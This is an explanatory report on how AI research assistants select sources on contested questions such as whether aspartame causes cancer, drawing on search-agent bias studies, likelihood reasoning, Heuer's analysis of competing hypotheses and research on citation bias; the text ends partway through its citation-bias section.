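# Should AI research assistants prefer sources that weigh rival hypotheses?

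## How AI research assistants choose sources on contested questions

An AI research assistant is a program that uses a large language model to find documents, read some of them and write an answer with citations. In the simplest design, retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool fetches documents for the question and the model answers from them. A deep research agent makes a plan, searches and reads in several rounds, then writes a report. Every such system has a source-selection policy, a rule that determines which sources it retrieves, reads and relies on, even if that rule is only the default behavior of its search engine and model. The policy matters most for contested questions, on which informed people or credible sources disagree.

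An AI research assistant could prefer sources that weigh rival hypotheses over sources that assert a single answer. This policy is appealing because an author who has set out the case against a view has at least considered that case. But an assistant selects sources at several points, and a preference applied at one point can't recover a document the assistant has already excluded. The question "is aspartame linked to cancer?" illustrates where these selections happen.

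Manufacturers have sweetened diet drinks with aspartame since the 1980s. In July 2023, two expert bodies published assessments of it together. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence linking it to one type of liver cancer. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) found the evidence of a link to cancer in humans "not convincing" and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 70 kg adult would need to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed that intake, according to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023).

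The individual studies are disputed too. In *Artificial sweeteners and cancer risk*, Debras and colleagues (2022) followed 102,865 French adults in the NutriNet-Santé cohort for a median of 7.8 years and found that higher aspartame intake was associated with a cancer rate about 15% higher. The review *Aspartame and Human Health* repeats this figure but calls the epidemiology mixed. *Should Atypical and Non-Representative Studies Such as NutriNet Santé Be Used to Drive Public Health Policy?* describes the cohort as thin, educated, weight-conscious women whose results may not apply to any population.

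### From the query to the finished answer

The assistant first turns the question into search terms. "Aspartame cancer risk" and "aspartame safety" are both reasonable choices, but they are likely to return different pages. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, measured how search terms affect people's beliefs. Their participants' own terms leaned weakly but consistently towards what the participants already believed. The researchers then randomly assigned other participants to search Google for one of two opposed phrases. Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase, by about one standard deviation in the case of caffeine. The difference disappeared when everybody saw the same results under different labels, so it came from the pages rather than the wording alone. An assistant that copies its user's phrasing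 into the search box would pick up the same slant.

A user's mistaken hunch can also mislead the model directly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested how ten models searched 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a known answer and 19 to 29 very short documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Luna was 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any document supporting the right one, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 15.2 points, so a wrong suggestion can cause errors after the search as well as during it.

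Search ranking then limits which sources the agent sees. In the standard set-up, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalises, a search returns only the top few entries, each with a title, an address and a snippet, and the agent must issue a separate command to fetch a page. The agent misses a source below the cut-off unless a later query finds it, and a source near the top has an advantage unrelated to its reliability. Xiao and Yu held the first page of results fixed and swapped only the positions of a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised wrong answers by between 7.6 and 66 points in nine models; the result for a tenth was unclear because some responses were missing. When the researchers placed the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they detected an order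 effect in only one model. The two conditions differ in more than order, and each document had fewer than twenty words, so the size of the effect may not transfer to real web pages.

Assistants also select sources when they choose which pages to open. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the right document, but gave it 43% of the time when it did not open that document. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the right document but still answered wrongly in about two thirds of those trials. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) ran two agents 18 times each on a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet. The OpenAI agent opened official documents and searched inside them. The Anthropic agent had a tool for fetching pages but never used it, and wrote every report from search results.

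A model may see only part of a page even after opening it. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, found that Google's snippets often leave out the context that would resolve a disagreement. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore downloaded the pages, but kept only the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) from each that best matched the query. This is a problem for any policy that favours balanced sources, because the cut can make a balanced source look one-sided. In a cohort study, the passage that best matches "is aspartame linked to cancer?" is probably the one reporting the association, while the discussion of other explanations may be several pages later.

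In larger systems, several model instances share the reading. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which each reader agent receives a search query and a note on what to look for, and returns snippets with citations. An aggregator then merges the snippets and removes overlapping evidence from the same source. Readers can miss evidence that the note doesn't cover. Research agents also give repetition more weight than they should. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues grouped the passages that six agents had retrieved into clusters of similar content. The agents drew mostly on what they had found early. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The researchers had picked the test queries because they provoked errors, but the pattern held in all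 six systems. For aspartame, this pattern would favour the much-repeated phrase "possibly carcinogenic" over a calculation about cans per day that appears in fewer places.

What an agent reads also affects what it searches for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started pairs of runs from the same first query and showed one run supporting documents first and the other opposing documents first. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs were issuing different queries, and 75.0% had chosen different sequences of documents. An agent also decides when to stop searching, and may stop before it finds any counter-evidence. The resulting report can rest on a lopsided sample of sources even if every citation is correct.

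An assistant makes its last selection while writing, when it decides which documents to cite and by what standard to judge them. In Sharma and Suchdev's study, the prompt called for special attention to growth but didn't specify how to judge it. When the OpenAI reports ranked the companies, they weighed growth against risk and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic reports focused on the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. An assistant writing about aspartame similarly chooses between asking whether the sweetener can cause cancer at any dose and asking whether it does so at the doses people consume.

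Checking citations will not catch every error. The critique of NutriNet-Santé attributes IARC's "limited evidence" to that cohort, but IARC and JECFA tied that finding to liver cancer and did not mention the cohort. An assistant could cite the critique accurately and still repeat a doubtful account of the classification. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability.

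### Why sources conflict, and how often

Sources disagree for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 queries by how each query's search results related to one another.

| Relation between the results | Example query | Queries | Scored against a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | Yes |
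| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | 115 | No |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | 115 | No |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 62 | Yes |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 5 | Yes |

The counts depend on which queries the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how common each type is on the web. The researchers attribute the scarcity of misinformation to search engines demoting misleading pages.

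Where a page is out of date or plainly wrong, the assistant should give the correct answer. The taxonomy's category for opinions and research outcomes is a problem because it prescribes a neutral summary of the viewpoints for both. The category includes "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" A neutral summary suits a difference in values, which no further evidence could settle. But paracetamol either outperforms placebo for a given kind of pain or it does not, even if the trials disagree. A neutral summary of conflicting findings risks false balance, the presentation of two positions as evenly supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Conflicting findings therefore need their own category, because the question has a correct answer even if nobody knows it yet and benchmark designers cannot look it up.

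The debate over aspartame includes nearly all of these conflicts. A 2022 page stating that IARC has never evaluated aspartame is out of date. The dispute over the French cohort is about findings. IARC and JECFA mostly complement each other, since IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all and JECFA assesses how likely harm is at a given exposure. Whether a small and uncertain risk justifies a warning label is largely a question of values.

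Search results can conflict even on much simpler questions. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, QACC, from about 1,500 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, each with a single factual answer. They collected up to ten Google results per question and counted a conflict whenever two pages, read separately, led to different answers, which is a looser test than contradiction. About 25% of the questions had conflicting results, as did almost 40% of those beginning with "how". Annotators who had to pick an answer most often went with the majority, but at least half the pages supported one answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. QACC leaves out subjective questions and questions with several answers, so the 25% applies to ordinary factual lookups. The rate for contested questions is presumably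 higher, but QACC does not measure it.

### Comparative and one-sided sources

A rival hypothesis is an answer that competes with the one a source favours. A comparative source states at least one rival and weighs evidence for and against it, whether or not it reaches a verdict. A one-sided source argues for or asserts one answer without weighing a rival. In the French cohort, an obvious rival to "aspartame raises cancer risk" is that people who use sweeteners differ from other people in ways that raise the risk. A paper that only mentions this possibility has stated the rival but not weighed it. Debras and colleagues began to weigh it by adjusting for body mass index, smoking and weight gain, then estimating how much of the association remained.

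A neutral tone is a poor sign that a source weighs rival hypotheses. An encyclopedia entry may report IARC's classification neutrally and mention no other reading of the evidence, while an angry polemic may examine its opponents' best studies one by one. Hedged wording is also a poor sign, because "may increase the risk" expresses uncertainty without naming anything else that could explain the data. The lack of a verdict doesn't show that any weighing took place either. An author can write "Experts disagree and more research is needed" with or without comparing the evidence carefully, and JECFA did reach a conclusion after weighing the animal and human evidence. Software can easily detect tone, hedges and missing verdicts, so an assistant looking for sources that weigh rival hypotheses could easily end up selecting for these features instead.

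### Five source-selection policies

Ranking by relevance orders documents by how closely their text matches the query. This takes little compute, but the results reflect any slant in the query. Ranking by authority puts official bodies, established journals and other reputable publishers first. For a query about aspartame, it would put IARC and JECFA at the top, so the assistant would start with two headlines that seem to disagree.

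Comparative preference, the policy this report examines, ranks sources that weigh rival hypotheses above one-sided ones. It could rank a short review that discusses both sides above the cohort study from which the review takes its numbers. It also requires more work from the assistant than ranking by relevance or authority. Software can judge relevance and authority from a title, a web address and a snippet, but finding out whether a document weighs a rival hypothesis requires reading a good part of it.

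Under paired-advocate retrieval, the assistant deliberately collects one-sided sources from each side of a question and compares them itself. Zhou, Chen and colleagues built the nearest working system, HypoSearch, to stop agents from settling on one line of search too early (*Explore Before Committing*, 2026). It writes out up to five hypotheses, gives each its own search branch and budget, and compares the evidence before answering. On a set of hard web-search questions, it raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Choosing the most confident answer from five ordinary runs reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from searching several times. Unlike paired-advocate retrieval, HypoSearch also lets a branch abandon its hypothesis rather than collect only evidence for it.

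Method-based inclusion selects studies by how researchers conducted them, whatever they concluded. *A Systematic Review of Nonsugar Sweeteners and Cancer Epidemiology Studies* covers 30 cohort studies, which follow people over time, and 60 case-control studies, which compare people with and without cancer. *The association of artificial sweeteners intake and risk of cancer* applies the same principle to existing meta-analyses, using a documented search of four databases. Neither procedure screens studies for discussion of rival explanations, so a one-sided paper with a sound design is included.

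One way to judge these policies is by calibration, which is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated assistant gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

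## What a source's treatment of rival hypotheses tells a reader

The strongest argument for preferring sources that weigh rival hypotheses is that an observation supports a hypothesis only relative to some alternative. According to the law of likelihood, evidence E favours hypothesis H over a rival R if E is more probable when H is true than when R is true. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) divided by P(E | R), measures how strongly E favours H over R. If the ratio is 1, E favours neither hypothesis, however well it fits H.

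Suppose a cohort study finds more cancer among people who consume more aspartame. Researchers would expect this result if aspartame caused cancer, but also if heavier people, who already have a higher risk of some cancers, drank more diet soda to lose weight. If a paper presents the finding only as support for the first explanation, the reader can't tell whether the result is ten times as likely under that explanation as under the second, or equally likely under both. Ten more studies that omitted the same comparison would not help.

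Some philosophers and statisticians go further and accept likelihoodism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes this as the view that statisticians should judge only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Preferring sources that weigh rival hypotheses doesn't depend on that view. On contested questions, people often disagree about the likelihoods, such as how probable the French cohort's result would be if aspartame were harmless. An author who weighs the rival has to judge that probability, and readers can then challenge the judgement.

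### How much a verdict is worth

Readers often can't assess the evidence themselves and have to rely on an author's conclusion. That conclusion is also evidence, and its value depends on how often the author would reach it if it were false.

An advocate might assert a hypothesis H with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who learns of the assertion should multiply the prior odds by this ratio, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A writer who weighs H against its rivals might assert H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is then 4, and even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of real writers.

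| Verdict | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 50% | Belief in H, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate asserts H | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Comparative author asserts H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Advocate declines to assert H | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% | 3% |
| Comparative author declines to assert H | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% | 3% |

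The advocate is a little more likely than the comparative author to assert H when it is true. The comparative author's assertion is stronger evidence only because that author seldom asserts H when it is false. With these numbers, an advocate who declines to assert H is as informative as a comparative author who declines to. If a toxicologist who had always defended sweeteners concluded that one of them was dangerous, a reader should pay attention, even if the paper never weighed a rival hypothesis.

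Several advocates can also provide as much evidence as one comparative author if they reach their conclusions independently. Three independent advocates who each multiply the odds by 1.5 give a combined ratio of about 3.4, which moves even odds to 77%. If all three rely on the same press release, the ratio stays near 1.5, and an assistant that counts each page as separate evidence will overestimate how much it has learned.

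The advantage also comes from the author's habits, not the format. If a timid reviewer asserts H with probability 0.5 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, which is lower than the advocate's. Preferring sources that weigh rivals therefore requires some reason to think their authors are better at avoiding false conclusions.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge their technical claims. One expert responds to every piece of evidence the other presents, but the other never manages to reply. The novice can reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice infers the conclusion from how the expert argued instead of from the truth of the premises.

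Goldman treats how well someone answers objections as an inconclusive sign of expertise, because a novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, and a skilled debater may seem better informed than a real expert. A single document is weaker evidence than a live debate, since its author chooses which objections to answer and the opponent can't respond. Goldman lists four other things a novice can check: whether other experts agree, how qualified people rate each expert, what interests each has, and how often each has been right before. An assistant that ranked sources only by how they treat rival hypotheses would ignore all four.

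### Chamberlin and Platt

The idea that researchers should work with several hypotheses at once is much older than the statistics. The geologist T. C. Chamberlin presented it to a meeting of naturalists in 1889 and published it the following year. *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* describes how a person with a single explanation becomes attached to it like a parent, then unconsciously notices the facts that fit and neglects the ones that don't. A premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory" that determines what its author looks for. This is one way an honest advocate could come to assert a false hypothesis as often as 60% of the time.

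Treating an explanation as a working hypothesis helps, but Chamberlin thought a working hypothesis could easily become a ruling theory. He proposed developing every tenable explanation from the start. An investigator with several hypotheses would be less likely to favour one, and each hypothesis would lead to its own tests.

H and its rival may both be partly right, as in Chamberlin's main example. Geologists disagreed about whether the basins of the Great Lakes came from old river valleys, excavation by glaciers, or a downward bend in the Earth's crust. Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed and that the real problem was to work out how much each had done. A source can set out two positions fairly and still mislead its readers if it treats them as mutually exclusive when both are partly right. In the French cohort, a small effect of aspartame and a difference between people who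 use it and people who don't might both contribute to the association.

Chamberlin observed that people can't put more than one line of thought into words at a time, so those who get used to thinking along several lines tend to say less. This matters when selecting sources, because a careful author may have weighed rival hypotheses and left most of that work out of the text.

*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) combines Chamberlin's method with Francis Bacon's idea of a decisive experiment. A researcher lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt's clearest example is the structure of benzene. There should be five versions of the molecule with two substituents if its bonds alternated between two kinds, but only three if the bonds were all equivalent.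 Chemists found three. In terms of the law of likelihood, that result was close to certain if the bonds were equivalent and close to impossible if they alternated, so a single finding was enough to decide between the two hypotheses.

Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because their researchers used this method systematically. The article was influential in fields from ecology to psychology, but according to *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* it also drew severe criticism for idealising its model fields and for weaknesses in its history and philosophy. Platt's argument also does poorly by the standard he recommends. He mentions other reasons why a field might move fast, such as how tractable the subject is and how much funding it gets, and calls them "important but inadequate". He then lists successes in fast fields that used the method,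 but doesn't look for slow fields that also used it, which would have helped to separate the explanations.

Platt also noticed that scientists can write up their papers as if they had been testing alternatives all along, even if they had not. Others, like the taciturn authors Chamberlin mentioned, compare hypotheses without showing it. The text is therefore an imperfect record of whether a comparison took place during the research.

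A paper that considers only one explanation can reject the hypothesis of no effect with great confidence without showing which of several possible causes produced the effect. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects the method of multiple working hypotheses to a debate between two approaches to statistics. Null hypothesis testing checks the data against a single hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, while model selection ranks several candidate explanations on the same data.

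### Heuer's matrix and the experiments on it

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), by Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, sets out a procedure for comparing hypotheses. The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, then draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst fills in the matrix one row at a time, marking whether that item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then removes the items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses and ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them. Finally, the analyst checks how far the ranking depends on a few key items, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

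Reading across each row shows which evidence helps to choose between the hypotheses. Heuer gives the example of a doctor taking a patient's temperature. A fever shows that the patient is ill, but so many illnesses cause fever that it does little to identify this one. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help to choose between them, however much of it there is. A matrix for aspartame might contain the following rows, whose findings are examples of what a study could report, not a summary of the research.

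| Possible finding | Aspartame causes cancer | Aspartame is harmless, but people at higher risk consume more of it | Does it help to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who consume more aspartame get more cancer | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| The difference disappears among people who had the same weight and smoking history at the start | Inconsistent | Consistent | Yes |
| People randomly assigned to consume aspartame get more cancer than those assigned a placebo | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes |

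A one-sided article might describe twenty studies that all belong in the first row. Heuer concluded that a written argument for a judgement is incomplete unless it also discusses the alternatives and why the author rejected them. Comparative preference would apply almost exactly the same rule to sources. Heuer explained that intelligence reports seldom met this standard because discussing alternatives made them longer and, many analysts felt, less persuasive, and because analysts worried that a reader might seize on an idea they had rejected.

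The procedure only approximates the law of likelihood. Heuer's basic ranking counts the evidence against each hypothesis and gives little weight to the evidence for it. It also has no step for base rates, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence came in. Heuer did suggest that analysts could write a probability in each cell of the matrix, which would bring it closer to a likelihood calculation.

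Intelligence agencies in the US and Britain adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses with little evidence that it worked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled test with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, half of whom were randomly assigned to a half-day of training in the method. Every analyst then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence such as the language he spoke. The researchers gave them each tribe's share of the population and how common each characteristic was within it. From these figures, the most probable tribe could be calculated as the Conda, at 46%.

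Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion. Training made analysts more likely to consider how well each item distinguished between the tribes (20 trained analysts did so, compared with 8 untrained). But only 3 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 untrained. Nine trained analysts also reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

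Neglecting the population shares was a serious mistake in this task. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%, and the correct final probabilities were 46% and 8%. Dividing each final probability by its starting share gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda, so the 12 items on their own supported the two tribes almost equally. The Conda were far more probable because there were six times as many of them. A source can compare the evidence for two hypotheses correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if it ignores how plausible they were beforehand.

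Other tests have also been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts assigned in the same experiment. The trained group was marginally less accurate, and its probabilities for the four tribes were more likely to add up to more than 100%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vaguer and came from informants of varying reliability, which is closer to real police work. Graduates using Heuer's method gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of graduates using no particular method, and they gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side. The cases had no known answers, so the experiment couldn't measure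 accuracy.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this mistake more common. An AI assistant that filled in a matrix from search results would face the same problem whenever several pages repeated one study. However, Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment, with only 24 participants, in which the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis.

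Dhami and colleagues told the untrained analysts to consider the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the others, so the experiment tested a formal way of comparing hypotheses against an informal one. None of this shows that comparing hypotheses is useless. The experiment tested how people reason, not whether published sources that weigh rivals are more often correct. But it gives a reason to doubt that a matrix, or a section headed "alternative explanations", makes an author's verdict reliable. The ratio of 4 in the model is still a guess.

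### When the true hypothesis is missing

A careful comparison can only identify the best of the hypotheses it includes. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. People rarely consider every possible explanation, and there is no obvious reason to expect that the right one will usually be among those they think of, so the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abduction*, 2011). *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, 1997) adds that the problem would remain even if the best explanation of any evidence were always the true one. People can choose only from the explanations they have come up with, so they need a further reason to believe that these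 include the right one.

Omitting a rival hypothesis can make another look much more probable than it is. Suppose three hypotheses are equally plausible at the start, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under the first, 0.05 under the second and 0.6 under the third. An author who compares only the first two will correctly find that the evidence favours the first by 4 to 1, but may then wrongly report that the first is 80% likely to be true. When the third is included, the first is only about 24% likely.

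Heuer gives the example of India's 1998 nuclear tests. Shortly before them, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts using the matrix would have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding its preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence of a concealed test.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén distinguishes philosophers who think van Fraassen's objection is mistaken from those who accept it and change the rule of inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, changes the rule so that a person must have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before inferring the best one. A person can therefore make the inference only fairly late in an inquiry, when they already know the subject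 well.

An assistant could apply Davey's condition by gathering hypotheses from many sources before it judges any of them. It should not take its list of rivals from the first balanced review it finds, because that list might omit the right answer. HypoSearch's five hypotheses might omit it too. The objection doesn't favour one-sided sources, though, because their authors considered only one hypothesis.

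### When experts no longer discuss the rival

A preference for sources that weigh rival hypotheses works less well on settled questions. A modern geology textbook explains mountains and earthquakes by the movement of plates, and it is unlikely to weigh the old theory that the Earth is expanding, because geologists rejected that theory long ago. People who still believe in an expanding Earth have good reason to discuss plate tectonics at length, since they must explain why they think most geologists are wrong. An assistant that prefers pages discussing both theories could end up reading mainly pages by people who believe the Earth is expanding.

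Even a small fringe can dominate such a selection. Suppose mainstream experts wrote 1,000 pages, of which 2% discuss the rejected theory, and its supporters wrote 50 pages, of which 80% discuss the mainstream one. An assistant that selects pages discussing the rival theory would read 20 mainstream pages and 40 fringe pages. Supporters wrote fewer than 5% of all the pages but two thirds of the ones the assistant reads. These numbers are also illustrative, but the result follows whenever one side feels much more need to answer the other. Selecting pages this way could also lead to false balance in the final answer.

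By the law of likelihood, an author's failure to mention a rival hypothesis is a bad sign only if an author who had weighed it properly would probably have mentioned it. Readers can expect a new cohort study on aspartame to discuss differences between users and non-users, which are an obvious concern, but they shouldn't expect a geology textbook to discuss rivals that are no longer credible. The preference for sources that weigh rival hypotheses should therefore apply only to rivals that are still credible.

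The assistant then has to know whether a question is settled before it can choose its sources, but it may be reading those sources to find out. Heuer's distinction between unproven and disproved hypotheses partly solves this problem. A hypothesis is unproven if nobody has found evidence for it, and disproved if there is positive evidence against it. When experts ignore a theory, the assistant can look for a source, even a decades-old one, that records the evidence against it. If it finds one, and independent experts still accept the result, it can stop penalising newer pages for leaving the theory out. If it finds no such source, it should keep considering the theory. This takes extra searching, and it won't rule out false ideas that are too obscure for anyone to have refuted.

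### When a one-sided study has the best data

The model of advocates and comparative authors covers only their verdicts. A primary study also contains data, and a reader who can assess the data doesn't have to rely on the author's conclusion. For example, a large trial's author might be certain that H is true and never mention an alternative. If the results are eight times as probable under H as under its rival, they still raise the probability of H from 50% to 89%. A balanced review that draws all its evidence from the same trial may be better written, but it adds no data.

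An assistant that ranked a review above a trial it summarizes would be relying on a summary instead of the evidence. It would do better to use sources that compare hypotheses to find which ones are credible and which studies bear on them, and then read those studies, even if they are one-sided. It should also avoid counting the review and the trial as independent evidence for the hypothesis they both support.

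Considering only one hypothesis can weaken a study's data as well as its discussion. Chamberlin warned that working from a single hypothesis leads people to follow one line of investigation and neglect others. If the designers of a cohort study on diet drinks never considered that heavier people might choose them, they may not have recorded participants' weight. Readers then couldn't use the data to test that explanation, however large the study was. For a primary study, what the researchers measured matters more than whether the paper has a balanced discussion.

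### A checklist for real engagement

The four questions below, which draw on Chamberlin, Platt, Heuer and Goldman, help an assistant tell whether a source really weighs a rival or just mentions it with a phrase like "some critics argue". They apply to rivals that are still credible, and the assistant has to ask them about the whole document, not an extract. A writer can fake good answers to all four, so good answers are a reason to read the source closely, but not to accept its conclusion.

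1. Does the author present the rival in its strongest form? For the French cohort, "the result could be chance" is an easy rival to dismiss. "People with a higher risk of cancer choose sweeteners more often" is harder, and a supporter of that view would recognise it.

2. Does the author discuss work by the rival's own proponents? A critic's summary may leave out their best evidence. The assistant should open at least one of the cited works and check that the description is fair. A fair description still leaves open whether the reference list as a whole is selective.

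3. Does the author report evidence against the favoured view? This means a specific finding that is more probable if the rival is true, along with an explanation of why it doesn't change the conclusion. A general paragraph about small samples and the need for caution doesn't qualify.

4. Does the author say what would change the verdict? Platt suggested asking of any theory what experiment could disprove it, and Heuer wanted analysts to name such observations in advance, so that they would find it harder to explain them away later. "More research is needed" is too vague. "We would abandon this conclusion if the association disappeared among people of the same weight" is specific enough for somebody to check.

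## How selective citation distorts the evidence a source appears to weigh

A source can pass all four checks and still misstate the evidence through its choice of citations. A review of aspartame might fairly present the case that the sweetener is harmless, quote supporters of that view and explain where they go wrong. But if it cites most of the studies that found a cancer risk and only a few of those that found none, readers will see a stronger case for harm than the research supports. Citation bias means choosing which studies to cite based on their findings, usually to favor those that support the author's view. It is hard to detect from the text because every citation may be accurate and the text doesn't show which studies were left out.

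### Measuring the skew in a reference list

Researchers measure citation bias by comparing the share of supportive studies in an author's reference list with the share among all the studies the author could have cited. If 80% of the cited trials favoured a drug but only half of the available ones did, the list is skewed towards the drug.

In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes what was probably the first use of this method on clinical trials, in 1987. He had tried to collect every double-blind trial that compared anti-inflammatory drugs in people with rheumatoid arthritis. For each trial report, he checked the references to earlier trials of the same two drugs, and counted an earlier trial as available if it had appeared more than two years before. The references over-represented results favouring the new drug in 44 reports, under-represented them in 22, and matched the available trials in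 the other 10. Better methods in the cited trials did not explain the skew, and the least-cited trials were not in obscure journals.

The 22 reports that leaned the other way don't necessarily show bias against new drugs. An author who picks three trials at random from an evenly divided set can't cite equal numbers from each side, so short lists often lean one way by chance. But if authors ignored the results when choosing trials, the lists should lean each way about equally often, and a split of 44 to 22 would be unlikely. The method can therefore detect bias across a group of authors, though it reveals little about one author with a short list.

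In 2005, Schmidt and Gøtzsche found a more extreme skew in narrative reviews, whose authors choose studies without fixed rules. Of 38 reviews recommending physical methods of controlling house dust mites for people with asthma, 27 over-represented trials with significant benefits in their reference lists and one under-represented them. The most-cited trial had only seven patients per group, and Gøtzsche says that its claimed benefit was a mistake. He was a party to this dispute, because his own systematic review, which eventually covered 55 randomised trials with 3,121 patients, had concluded that such methods don't work. However, anyone can check the skew by recounting the references.

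Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, combined 52 studies of citation bias from many disciplines. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that they had found support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as others (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, report that 29 of the 52 studies found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. Gøtzsche complained that the 2017 review's search missed both of his papers, even though they had "reference bias" in their titles and the team had searched for that phrase.

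The ratio of 2.7 concerns the hypothesis of the cited article's authors and counts citations from everyone, so it doesn't show that people mainly cite their own side. Urlings and colleagues tested for this in 169 publications about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Publications that concluded it was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that concluded it was not. But they found no clear sign that authors preferred publications whose outcome matched their own (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.42). In this literature, an assistant couldn't have avoided the bias by distrusting authors with strong opinions. Some other influences were larger than the study's outcome. For example, the odds of a citation were about five times as high when the two publications shared an author.

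### What the skew does to the balance of evidence

Suppose a field has equal numbers of studies for and against a hypothesis, and each supportive study receives 2.7 times as many citations as each opposing one. The supportive studies then receive 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 73%, of the citations. More generally, if a share *s* of all studies is supportive and the citation ratio is *r*, the supportive share of citations is *rs*/(*rs* + 1 − *s*).

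| Supportive share of all studies | Supportive share of citations if the ratio is 1.6 | Supportive share of citations if the ratio is 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 27% | 37% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 75% | 83% | 89% |

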